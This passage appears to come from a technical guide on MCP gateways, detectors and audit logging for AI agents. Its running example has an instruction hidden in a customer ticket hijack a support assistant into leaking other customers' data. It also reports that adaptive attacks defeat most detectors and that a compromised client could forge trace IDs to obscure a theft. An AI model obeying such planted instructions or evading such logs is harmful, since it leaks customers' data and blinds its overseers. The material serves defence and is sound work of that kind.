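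Gateways also have to decode some values before comparing them, because clients encode text that headers can't carry directly, such as the "ã" in "São Paulo". Otherwise, a rule that matches the plain name would miss the encoded one.

A header that matches the body can still be false, because the model or a malicious client chose the argument. Körbächer suggests limiting calls by tenant with a counter based on two headers. If either header holds a tenant name from the arguments, a client could get a new allowance by changing the name. The gateway should take the tenant from the verified token, as the server does.

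### Calls that never reach the gateway

None of these rules apply to calls to local servers, because those calls bypass a network gateway. If a local server then contacts its vendor's cloud, that traffic may pass through the gateway, but as ordinary web requests with no MCP tool name.

Companies can partly make up for this on the employee's computer. Clients can check local calls before they run, and Microsoft's IT department puts local servers in containers with tight limits on files and network access. A container limits the damage a server can do but doesn't check whether an individual call is appropriate.

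Employees may also connect to remote servers without using the gateway. Gerstenhaber and Johnson call this *shadow MCP* when the company never approved the server, and a *portal bypass* when an employee connects directly to an approved server and so avoids the gateway's rules and records.

Cloudflare used to identify MCP traffic by searching for "mcp" in web addresses, which missed servers without it in their addresses. In August 2026, Cloudflare added a filter that checks for the protocol's version header. Administrators can use it to block MCP traffic that doesn't come through Cloudflare's portal. The filter can miss the first request from an older client and any client that omits the header.

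The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses, which doesn't depend on recognising MCP. To prevent a portal bypass as well, the manufacturer would have to let only the gateway contact the ticketing server. Neither measure helps when an employee works from a device outside the manufacturer's control. In that case, the ticketing company has to refuse direct connections, for example by accepting connections from the manufacturer's staff only from the gateway's network address.

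A company also has to find the servers it doesn't know about. The NSA recommends regular scans of the local network, but these won't find an employee's connection to an outside server. Microsoft wants to combine data from employees' computers, code repositories, development tools and its gateway in one inventory. It says it is still working towards detecting unknown servers automatically, so a smaller company shouldn't assume its own list is complete.

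### One place with everyone's access

In Red Hat's sample configuration, the gateway uses a single Vault credential to fetch every employee's stored keys. An attacker who took over the gateway could probably use it to collect all the keys. The gateway also handles every argument and result in readable form, including tickets and e-mails that the manufacturer would otherwise keep in separate systems.

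Defenders of the design reply that the alternative is to spread the same credentials across hundreds of computers, where they are harder to protect and replace. Red Hat adds that Vault logs every access to a credential. Both points are reasonable, but with a central store the likely failure is one large theft instead of many small ones. Short-lived tokens reduce the loss, as does a gateway that fetches a credential only when an employee makes a call.

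The gateway also becomes a single point of failure. Microsoft's gateway refuses calls when its checks fail, so an outage could stop the assistant for the whole company. If it let calls through instead, an attacker would have a reason to cause an outage. The manufacturer could reduce the disruption by running several copies of the gateway. The copies would need to share their call counts, because otherwise an agent could use its full allowance of calls on each one.

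### Buying the gateway as a service

If the manufacturer buys its gateway from a vendor, the vendor becomes the fifth company involved in answering ticket 48213. The vendor can read the ticket and the reply, and it may hold tokens for both providers. The manufacturer therefore takes on risk from the vendor's staff, suppliers and software faults.

Cloudflare's *Securing the AI Revolution* argues for a single entry point to all of a company's MCP servers, because a company can't protect what it can't see. Cloudflare sells such a product, but the argument has merit for a company that can't staff its own gateway. A vendor can also limit what the service can do. In Cloudflare's portal, employees still authorize access to their own accounts, and the client secret that an administrator stores is used only to fetch updated lists of tools and prompts.

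A company with enough staff can run an open-source gateway instead, such as Red Hat's or agentgateway. This keeps the data in-house but leaves the company responsible for configuration mistakes like those in the published samples.

In May 2026, the NSA described security proxies that can parse MCP as limited and still maturing, and urged caution with sensitive data. The headers introduced in July make these proxies easier to build, but they don't show whether a product protects the tokens it holds. Before buying one, the manufacturer should ask which credentials the vendor stores, who can read the decrypted traffic, and what happens to calls when the service fails.

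## What a gateway can check in results and across calls

The rules for requests would allow the call for ticket 48213 because the problem is in the reply, not the call. A gateway can inspect that reply before the model reads it, and it can use the results of earlier calls to decide whether to allow a later one.

### How a response scan works

Microsoft's draft gateway specification has a separate stage for tool results. The gateway passes every result to a scanner that looks for five kinds of content:

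| Content | What the scanner looks for | Likely effect on the manufacturer's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tags | Imitations of the markers that set off a model's own instructions | Few false alarms, because customers rarely type them |
| Commands to the model | Phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions | Catches crude attacks and misses ones that read like a normal request |
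| Credentials | Keys, tokens and passwords | Catches a password that a customer pasted in |
| Personal data | Social Security numbers, e-mail addresses, card numbers | Flags any ticket that contains the customer's e-mail address |
| Web addresses that carry data | Links with sensitive-looking values in them | May flag an ordinary password-reset link |

If the scanner finds something, the gateway applies one of three policies. "Block" rejects the whole result. "Sanitize" replaces the matched text with a marker and delivers the rest. "Log" delivers the result unchanged and records the finding. If the scanner fails, the gateway blocks the result.

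The default policy, "block", would be close to unusable for a service department, because most tickets contain an e-mail address. "Sanitize" would deliver the ticket without the address, which the department needs to reply. The specification sets one default policy for all flagged results, so the manufacturer would have to add its own policy for each kind of content. For example, it could log e-mail addresses, remove keys and card numbers, and block suspected instructions.

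Removing the matched text works for credentials, because that text is the dangerous part. With an injected instruction, the scanner may match only the opening phrase, and the request for other customers' tickets would still reach the model. Blocking the whole result is safer for injected instructions, but a search might return 50 open tickets in one result, and one hostile ticket would block the other 49. The gateway should scan each ticket separately where the format allows it.

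The NSA also recommends checking the length of each output. Microsoft's specification limits the size of arguments but not of results. The manufacturer could write its own rule limiting each `get_ticket` result to one ticket of at most 20,000 characters. This would stop a faulty server from delivering a whole table of tickets, but it would do little against hidden instructions, which can fit in two sentences.

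Simple pattern checks also block harmless text. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a scanner they had built. Its pattern check for outputs ran by mistake on the start of each input and refused 23 of 1,521 harmless texts, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

### How well trained detectors do

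Many products replace or supplement patterns with a detector, a small model trained to score how much a text looks like an injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on tool results from two simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office, travel, banking and chat tasks, while τ-bench, which is closer to the manufacturer's case, covers customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu ran each environment's correct tool calls once without attacks and once with planted instructions, so it was clear which results contained an attack.

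These are six of the fifteen. The false-alarm figures use each detector's default threshold, and the detection figures use a threshold that allows 1% false alarms:

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
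| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% |

PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. It came first on BIPIA, an older injection benchmark, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. A manufacturer that chose by BIPIA score would have picked one of the worst detectors for AgentDojo. Liu concludes that a detector works on text that has the same form as its training data, so buyers should test detectors on their own agents' tool results.

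Other evaluations also found a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), wrapping harmless text in JSON, a common format for tool results, raised one detector's false alarm rate to about 72%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set thresholds for 1% false alarms on direct attacks and found that the detectors then missed 69% to 97% of one class of indirect attacks. Commercial detectors have the same trade-off. On two sets of prompts in *BELLS-O* (2026), the commercial product Lakera Guard caught 92% of attacks and LLM Guard caught 52%, but the two also flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts.

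A gateway can instead ask a general-purpose language model whether a result contains an injection. Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), detection of indirect attacks ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

A separate check can be worthwhile even if the assistant runs on a strong model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages with planted instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

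All of Liu's attacks came from published collections. An attacker who can test wordings against a particular detector should do better, so the detection rates in the table are upper limits. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

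### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hostile results are rare. Suppose a gateway scans 100,000 results a day, of which 10 are hostile, with a detector that catches 95% of hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

hostile results flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless results flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The company gets about 1,010 alarms a day, and 9 or 10 of them are real. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take about 34 hours of work a day. If the gateway blocks every flagged result without review, employees lose about 1,000 harmless results a day. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that because most real traffic is harmless, even a modest false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable.

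The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% of harmless results for half of the alarms to be real. The Horizon-Labs detector raised no false alarms on AgentDojo, but that test had only 339 harmless results. If they were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. At the 0.7% rate measured on τ-bench, the detector would raise about 700 false alarms a day.

### Delay and referrals

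Small detectors add little delay. On a laptop, Prompt Guard 2 took about 31 milliseconds per document and PIGuard about 43, according to *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026). Half of those documents had 37 words or fewer, so a long ticket history would take longer. In the same test, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of injections that activate only when a certain condition holds, and PIGuard caught 40.5%.

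To save time, some scanners run fast checks on everything and send only unclear cases to a slower model. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes one such scanner, MCP-Guard, which starts with pattern matching, then uses a trained detector and finally a language model. MCP-Guard's developers report 96.01% accuracy for the detector but no false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't repeat the calculation above for it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's scanner, CASCADE, has a similar design. It took about 12 milliseconds per text without the language model. The model reviewed about a third of the texts, and those took 2.5 seconds each. CASCADE can allow a text, refuse it or refer it to a person, so its false-alarm rate depends on whether referrals count as false alarms. Without the model, it refused 1.5% of harmless texts and referred another 10.2%, for a total of 11.7%. At that referral rate, a company with 100,000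 mostly harmless results a day would have to review about 10,000 of them by hand.

Both figures may be too low for real traffic. Nearly two-thirds of the test texts used one of five fixed frames, and the frame alone revealed whether a text was hostile. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a frame, CASCADE refused or referred 21% of the harmless ones. The developers deserve credit for publishing this about their own product, and similar problems may affect other vendors' headline rates.

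Combining defences also has drawbacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a system by Jamshidi and colleagues that uses signed tool definitions, review by a language model and simple rules. With everything switched on, the system raised false alarms to 21.6% and cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

### Tests of whole gateways

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways in their default settings, including Amazon's AgentCore, agentgateway and LiteLLM. Of the 150 attacks in its security test, 102 hid instructions in the tools themselves and 48 put hostile text in the data that tools returned.

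Four of the gateways give the model the full list of tools. The other three give it a few search tools, so it sees a tool's definition only after searching for it, which keeps some poisoned definitions away from it. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools succeeded about half the time through the full-list gateways and about 31% of the time through the others. The model has to read returned data under both designs, and the success rates of attacks hidden in that data differed by no more than about three percentage points.

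Attacks can also succeed less often because the agent completes few tasks of any kind. With the older GPT-5.1 behind the Enkrypt gateway, attacks through tools succeeded 11.3% of the time, but the agent completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. Enkrypt was also the slowest gateway, taking 2.6 to 5.4 seconds per tool call with GPT-5.4, compared with about 0.6 seconds for the full-list gateways. These times include the tools' own running time.

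In May 2026, the NSA described MCP-aware proxies as still maturing and said they "may offer partial mitigations". Later test results are consistent with that assessment. The best detectors now catch most known attacks on tool results with few false alarms. But Zheng and colleagues didn't measure result scanning on its own, and Liu tested open detectors rather than complete gateway products, so buyers still have little independent evidence about how well a particular gateway's scanner works.

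### Rules that follow data from call to call

A gateway can also pass the text through unchanged and restrict what the model can do after reading it. For the manufacturer, the simplest rule would block any e-mail to an outside address once the assistant has read a ticket. This would stop the leak through ticket 48213, but it would also block every reply to a customer.

A more useful rule takes account of whose data the assistant has read. Let *L* be the set of customers whose tickets the assistant has read during the task, and let *c* be the customer who will receive the e-mail. The gateway allows the e-mail only if:

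*L* ⊆ {*c*}

In other words, the assistant may write to a customer only if it has read no other customer's tickets. In the attack, customer A is the attacker:

| Call | *L* after the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` for ticket 48213 | {A} | Allowed |
| `search_tickets` for other tickets | {A, B, C} | Allowed |
| `send_email` to customer A | {A, B, C} | Refused |

The rule does not depend on the body of the e-mail, so an attacker gains nothing by having the model disguise the stolen details. But it also blocks a legitimate reply if the assistant looked up how colleagues fixed the same fault for customer B. The manufacturer could have a person review the blocked replies, which would mean reading far fewer messages than approving every reply.

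To apply such a rule, the gateway must have:

- a list of the tools that return private data, and of the tools that send data out
- the customer to whom each ticket and each e-mail address belongs
- a reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same task

MCP doesn't supply the last item, because the current version has no sessions. The host would have to attach a task number to each call, and its own code must choose that number. If the model could choose it, a hijacked assistant could switch to a new number just before sending the e-mail, and *L* would be empty.

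Software can help label the list of tools. Zha and colleagues had a program label MCP tools as sources of data or as ways for data to leave, and 96.0% of the labels they checked by hand were right. Some rules also depend on whether outsiders can write a piece of text, which can differ between fields of the same result. MCPSec, a tool described in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), identifies fields that outsiders can write, such as pull request titles, from a server's descriptions alone. It missed only one of 95 tools with confirmed injection weaknesses, but it deliberately errs towards flagging too much, so an administrator would still have to review its list.

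### When the model rewords the data

The rule above is coarse because it treats everything the assistant has read as possibly in the e-mail. A finer rule would check whether the e-mail contains customer B's details. Data-loss prevention products, which search outgoing traffic for sensitive content, can do this for unchanged text, such as a contract number or a copied paragraph. But if the model turns a price of €4,250 into "a little over four thousand", a search for the original finds nothing.

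A monitor can track data through ordinary software by following each copy a program makes from one place in memory to another. Tracking is harder with a language model because it writes new text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further difficulties. A ticket can influence which tool the model calls without any of the ticket's words appearing in the call. The assistant can also save a note and use it days later, when the record of where the note came from is gone.

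Their system, NeuroTaint, compares meaning as well as wording. If it finds no match, it checks whether the model would still have made the call without the suspicious text. It also records where stored notes came from. On 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, 92.1% of the data flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Because NeuroTaint analyses logs after the event, it could help the manufacturer discover that customer B's price had leaked, but it couldn't have stopped the e-mail.

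Other systems avoid the problem by controlling what the model handles. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone. For "read ticket 48213 and e-mail the customer a reply", the plan has no search for other tickets, and text in the ticket can't add one. CaMeL then checks at each tool call where the data came from and where it may go. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces the labels as the agent runs. Some designs give the model a placeholder instead of the data, so it can pass a value along but not reword it.

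Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that such tracking slows agents down considerably, which limits its use where people are waiting for an answer. CaMeL also has to control how the agent plans its work, so a company can't get the same protection just by installing a gateway.

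### Scanning compared with fixed limits

Aljumaily and colleagues compared the two approaches on 13 tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their strictest set of limits allowed only actions that fit the user's task and restricted where confidential data could go. Under these limits, the models still attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% got through. With a detector and marked outside text instead of these limits, the models obeyed the attacker in 12% and 0% of cases.

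So the detector did better with the larger model, though the attacks were fixed in advance, which favours a detector. The researchers also simulated an attacker who keeps adapting. Every defence based on prompts and detectors eventually failed, while the strictest limits still blocked all severe actions. But the researchers assumed that detectors weaken with each attempt, which their results for the larger model contradict, so the simulation is weak evidence for how quickly detectors fail.

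The better argument for fixed limits is that they work the same way however persuasive the hostile text is. How many attacks they stop depends on how carefully someone writes them. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, a simple list of allowed tools would have let through 27, basic checks on arguments 18, thorough checks 6, and the strictest limits 1. An attacker can often get past a basic check by adding a second recipient or using an address that resembles an approved one.

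The NSA suggests a data-loss prevention product as an alternative to an outgoing proxy. If the proxy allows only a short list of websites, the assistant can't send data to an attacker's site in a web address. But the assistant could still leak a ticket by e-mail, because a proxy that checks only destinations would allow the connection to the e-mail company, which the manufacturer has approved. The recipient's address is in the `to` argument, so the gateway has to apply the limit there.

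The NSA also suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The manufacturer could give its service assistant the ticket and e-mail tools, and give web research to a separate assistant with no access to customer data. A malicious instruction on a web page would then reach only the research assistant, which could not leak that data.

Fixed limits don't check the content of an allowed message. An instruction hidden in ticket 48213 could make the assistant tell customer A, in a permitted reply, that the manufacturer will replace the pump free of charge. No other customer's data is involved, so the rule on *L* allows the e-mail. A detector might catch the instruction. If it doesn't, the promise goes out unless the employee reads the reply first and stops it.

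## Audit records when several companies hold the logs

If the assistant sends other customers' details to the writer of ticket 48213, somebody at the manufacturer will have to find out how it happened. An auditor would ask who requested the work, which agent acted, and under what authority. They would also ask which tool the agent called, how the tool was defined at the time, what arguments the agent sent, what the tool returned, and which policy decision allowed the call.

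The gateway can record most of this because it handles every call to both providers. Its entry for the e-mail might look like this, with an asterisk beside each field that the NSA recommends:

```text
  time          2026-12-02T09:14:21Z
  trace ID      TRACE-ID
* user          employee-317
* agent         ASSISTANT-METADATA-URL
* source        EMPLOYEE-COMPUTER-ADDRESS
  authority     issuer LOGIN-COMPANY-ISSUER,
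                audience EMAIL-SERVER-URL, scope email:send
* tool          send_email
  definition    SHA-256 of the definition in use
* arguments     to, subject and body, in full
* result        SHA-256 of the result
  decision      allowed, no approval required
```

The agency also wants logs to help detect authorization failures and repeated or malformed requests, so refused calls need entries too. It doesn't ask for each entry to include the token's scope or the tool's definition, but both would help. The scope shows whether the assistant had more access than the job needed, and the definition shows whether a change to the tool could explain what the model did. The entry must not contain the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token until it expired.

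Two published formats record less than this. One is the audit entry in Microsoft's draft gateway specification. The other is the entry an application should write when an agent runs a tool, as described in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. That document comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity.

| Question | Microsoft's gateway entry | OpenTelemetry's tool entry |
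|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Which agent? | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Under what authority? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Which tool? | Recorded | Recommended |
| Which definition? | Fingerprint in a separate store | Description recommended, if available |
| What arguments? | Recorded | Only if the developer opts in |
| What came back? | Only the scanner's findings, in a separate entry | Only if the developer opts in |
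| Which policy decision? | Decision, reason and approval status | Only an error type, if the call failed |

OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page adds fields for the MCP method, protocol version, resource address and session, but none for the user or the token. The session field does not apply under protocol version 2026-07-28, which has no sessions. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI tools still have "Development" status, so they may change, but developers already build on them. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a Go package built on them.

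With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the record of the leak would show that the assistant called `get_ticket`, `search_tickets` and `send_email`, but not which tickets it read, what it emailed or to whom. The record would be the same if the assistant had looked up how colleagues fixed a similar pump and then sent a good reply.

### Reconstructing the e-mail

Suppose customer B complains three weeks later that customer A knows its contract price. Five parties may have relevant logs. What each one really keeps is up to that company, but this is what each is in a position to record:

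| Log | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The employee's request, the ticket's text, the model's output, and every call and result | What happened inside the providers' systems |
| Gateway | The time, agent, arguments and decision for each call | What the employee asked for |
| Ticketing company | `employee-317` opened ticket 48213, then searched other customers' tickets | Why, and what happened to the results |
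| E-mail company | `employee-317` sent this text to customer A | Where the text came from |
| Login company's authorization server | When the employee approved the assistant, and which tokens it issued | The calls, because each server can check a signed token by itself |

The investigator could start with the e-mail company's copy of the message and find the matching `send_email` call in the gateway's log. The gateway had allowed a `search_tickets` call a few seconds earlier. The host's log shows that the employee asked only for ticket 48213 and a reply, and that the ticket contained instructions for the assistant to look up other customers. That order of events makes a hidden instruction by far the most likely explanation.

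The model's reason for running the search is still an inference, because none of the five logs records it. The model might have been looking for similar faults and then copied too much into its reply. The model supplier's records wouldn't settle this either if they contain only the same inputs and outputs as the host's log.

Without the host's log, the manufacturer has only the providers' records. The ticketing company's records show an employee looking through other customers' tickets, and the e-mail company's records show the same employee sending the contents to an outsider. Both companies took the name from the token's `sub` field, which identifies the employee even when the model chose the call. The manufacturer could therefore accuse somebody who only asked for a reply to a ticket. A dishonest employee could also blame the assistant for a search they had requested, and the manufacturer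 couldn't disprove this from the providers' logs.

If the ticketing company also logs the token's client identifier, an investigator can see that the call came through the assistant. The optional `act` field could identify the agent more precisely. Neither shows what the employee typed, so the manufacturer needs to keep the host's record of the request. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap mentions a possible way for clients to attest that a person is present. Such an attestation could distinguish an overnight job from a live conversation, but the assistant leaked customer B's price while a person was present.

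The NSA recommends recording source information from HTTP headers, but the source address may not identify the employee who made a call. If every call goes through the gateway, the ticketing company may see the same network address for all 500 employees.

### Linking entries across companies

Matching log entries by time works for a single e-mail when traffic is light, but less well when 50 people send 1,500 replies a day and the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, solves this with an identifier sent with each request.

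The host creates the identifier when the employee makes the request, and the client puts it in the `_meta` field of every call that follows:

```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task, and the following 16 identify the individual step. The final `01` means that the caller may have recorded this trace. Two optional fields, `tracestate` and `baggage`, carry further information for monitoring tools.

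Some development kits already put the trace context values in `_meta`. The Model Context Protocol proposal on trace context fixed the names of the three values so that different products would look for them in the same place, but it doesn't require clients to send them. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, notes that keeping the values in the message instead of the HTTP headers means they also work with local servers.

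According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, a trace can follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree. That requires all the records to reach one monitoring system. The manufacturer and the ticketing company will normally have separate systems. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, also says that client and server produce separate traces by default. Investigators working across companies therefore use the trace ID mostly as a search term, copying it from the host's log and asking each provider for the entries that contain it.

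Those entries may not exist, because monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the host, the gateway and both providers each kept a random 1% and chose independently, the chance that all four kept the trace of the leak would be:

0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

If the other three followed the host's choice, it would be 1 in 100. The standard encourages this but treats the flag as a recommendation, because a caller could abuse it or have a bug. Even 1 in 100 is too low for an audit, so a company has to keep every audit entry and store the entries separately from sampled traces.

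### What a shared identifier doesn't prove

The caller supplies the trace ID, and nothing in the ID shows who generated it. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the official Ruby SDK passes the ID to the server's code unchanged. A compromised client could reuse the ID of an earlier, harmless task, which would group the log entries for a theft with that task. It could also start a new trace between reading the tickets and sending the e-mail, so that the entries for the two steps would not be grouped together.

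Linked entries can also disagree. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, gives an example in which an agent tries to call a tool named `delete_customer_data`. The agent's entry has the status "OK", but the gateway's entry, which has the same trace ID, shows that the gateway refused the call with a 403 error. An auditor who read only the agent's log could conclude that the agent had deleted the data.

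Servers should use the caller's trace ID only to search the logs. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, does this. It accepts a trace ID only after the caller has authenticated, and the ID does not affect what the caller may do.

Sharing a trace ID also weakens the separation MCP keeps between servers. If the ticketing company and the e-mail company receive the same ID, they could compare logs and match the ticket to the reply. IETF (2024) warned in a draft about network equipment that trace headers could help outsiders map a managed network. The manufacturer's gateway could send each provider a different trace ID and keep a private list of which IDs belong together. An investigation would then depend on that list, but the providers couldn't match their records without the manufacturer's help.

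### The end of MCP's own logging

MCP's logging feature lets a server send the client messages about what the server is doing, each with one of eight severity levels from "debug" to "emergency", but it is not an audit trail. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows a server to send these messages only if the client asks for them in that request, and even then the server may send none. The messages must not contain information that identifies a person, which probably rules out the name of the employee who made the call.

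Version 2026-07-28 deprecated the feature. The Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features allows its removal in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. The maintainers plan releases for March and September 2027, so September is the earliest likely date for removal.

In place of the old logging feature, they recommend that a local server write to standard error, a text channel that the host can capture on the same computer. For structured monitoring, they recommend OpenTelemetry. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* says of the old feature, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." A remote provider's OpenTelemetry records go wherever the provider sends them, usually to its own monitoring system. The calling company therefore loses a standard way to receive a provider's log messages, although the old feature carried little that an auditor could use.

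The March 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol listed audit trails first among the problems that companies kept running into. No working group for enterprise needs existed yet, so the maintainers asked the people affected to help define the work.

According to the next Model Context Protocol roadmap, published in August, enterprise work had concentrated on security and mostly improved authorization. Audit trails are not among the roadmap's five priorities, and the version updated on 16 November, which moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, doesn't include them either. The roadmap does include agent identity, which would make the "which agent" field more reliable. The maintainers also plan to add version labels for results to the caching feature, which might help an auditor establish which version of a ticket the model read. Neither change would give companies a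 common audit record. Work outside the roadmap can still get into a release, but a company that needs audit records today has to design its own.

### Showing that nobody changed a record

Anyone who can edit a log can remove the entry that embarrasses them. Several methods make this harder:

| Method | What it shows | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a result | A stored copy matches what the gateway received | The NSA recommends it, and a gateway can do it alone |
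| Chained hashes | Nobody changed earlier entries after an outsider received the latest hash | Established technique, but not part of MCP |
| Signature with a shared key | Somebody who holds the key wrote the message | Part of Microsoft's draft gateway specification |
| Signature with a private key | The holder of that one key signed the message | The NSA suggests adding it to MCP messages |
| Append-only storage | The storage system refused changes until a set date | Cloud companies sell it, and MCP doesn't require it |
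| Signed receipt | The provider acknowledged this request and this result | Not part of MCP |

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain to hide a change, so the manufacturer should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day. The administrator could then rewrite at most one day of entries without anyone noticing.

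A shared key is fine for two programs that trust each other, but it's weak evidence in a dispute. If the manufacturer and a provider both hold the key, an auditor can't tell which of them produced the signature. A private key avoids this because only one party has it.

Signed receipts would be the most useful addition for calls between companies. The ticketing server would sign a short statement containing the time and the hashes of the request and the result, and the manufacturer would keep it. The ticketing company then couldn't deny that it had returned customer B's ticket. The NSA said in May that MCP relies on the encrypted connection to protect message integrity and has no protection of its own. It suggested adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to the messages, which would supply much of what a receipt needs. Neither of the later roadmaps includes this.

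Microsoft says that its gateway produces an "immutable audit trail", but the specification only requires the gateway to give anyone who reads the log an immutable copy. It doesn't prevent an administrator from changing the original. The specification also lets a company forward each entry to outside storage as the gateway writes it, which a company should do if it wants reliable evidence. Microsoft's separate server component keeps only the latest 1,000 calls by default. If the ticketing company used that setting, the manufacturer's staff alone would fill the history in less than a working day by opening 1,500 tickets.

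These methods protect an entry only after it is written. A compromised gateway can still write a false entry, sign it and store it permanently. Agreement between two companies' logs is better evidence, because an attacker would have to compromise both. The hashes match only if both companies hash exactly the same bytes, so a gateway must hash a ticket before removing a card number from it.

### Complete records and private data

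A complete audit log duplicates everything the assistant handled. The entry for the unwanted e-mail contains customer B's price in its arguments, so anyone who can read the log can read the price. Tickets may also contain passwords that customers pasted in.

This is why OpenTelemetry leaves arguments and results out by default, while the NSA wants the exact arguments in the log. An investigator needs the text of an e-mail, which engineers looking for a slow server can do without. OpenTelemetry also mentions the cost of storage, but that hardly matters for a company of this size, whose 1,500 tickets a day come to about 30 megabytes at 20,000 characters each.

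For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log. Engineers could then see that a call took two seconds, but only investigators could open the message. This suits the manufacturer well, although OpenTelemetry hasn't yet standardised the reference format, so each company has to choose its own.

Storing only a hash of the result, as the NSA suggests, exposes less data than storing the full result. But if somebody edits the ticket after the call, the hash will only show that the text has changed, and nobody can recover the old text from it. Hashes also don't reliably hide short values. There are only 100,000 five-digit ticket numbers, so anyone could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

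Credentials need a stricter rule because they have no value as evidence. The gateway should delete the `Authorization` header before it writes anything, and scan arguments and results for keys and passwords. MCP's ban on credentials in log messages covers only its deprecated logging feature, so it doesn't apply to a gateway's own files.

How long each company keeps its log matters as much as what the log contains. If the host keeps its log for a year, the gateway for 90 days and the e-mail company for 14, the manufacturer can reconstruct the full sequence for only 14 days. Customer B complained after three weeks, when the e-mail company's records would already have been deleted. Asana took 34 days to discover the fault in its server, so a 30-day log would no longer have covered the first days of the exposure.

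### Access to other companies' logs and the law

MCP gives a calling company no way to request a provider's log entries. Asana let affected customers ask for logs, but decided to do so only after the fault. The manufacturer would do better to agree in its contracts, before it connects the assistant, which fields each provider records, how long it keeps them and how quickly it hands over the entries for a given trace ID.

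The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the manufacturer some support if its tickets contain personal data. Under Article 28, a company that processes personal data for another must provide the information needed to show that it meets its obligations, and must allow audits. The ticketing company would normally have these duties, but they don't entitle the manufacturer to every raw log entry. Under Article 33, the ticketing company must report a personal data breach to the manufacturer without undue delay. The manufacturer generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should give the approximate number of people affected where possible, which is hard to estimate without a record of which tickets the assistant read.

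The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. It bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so they cannot lawfully keep logs containing personal data forever in case of an investigation.

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An assistant that answers questions about pumps would not normally be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would be, and the requirements could cover its tool calls. The employer would not have to keep logs that only an outside tool provider controls.

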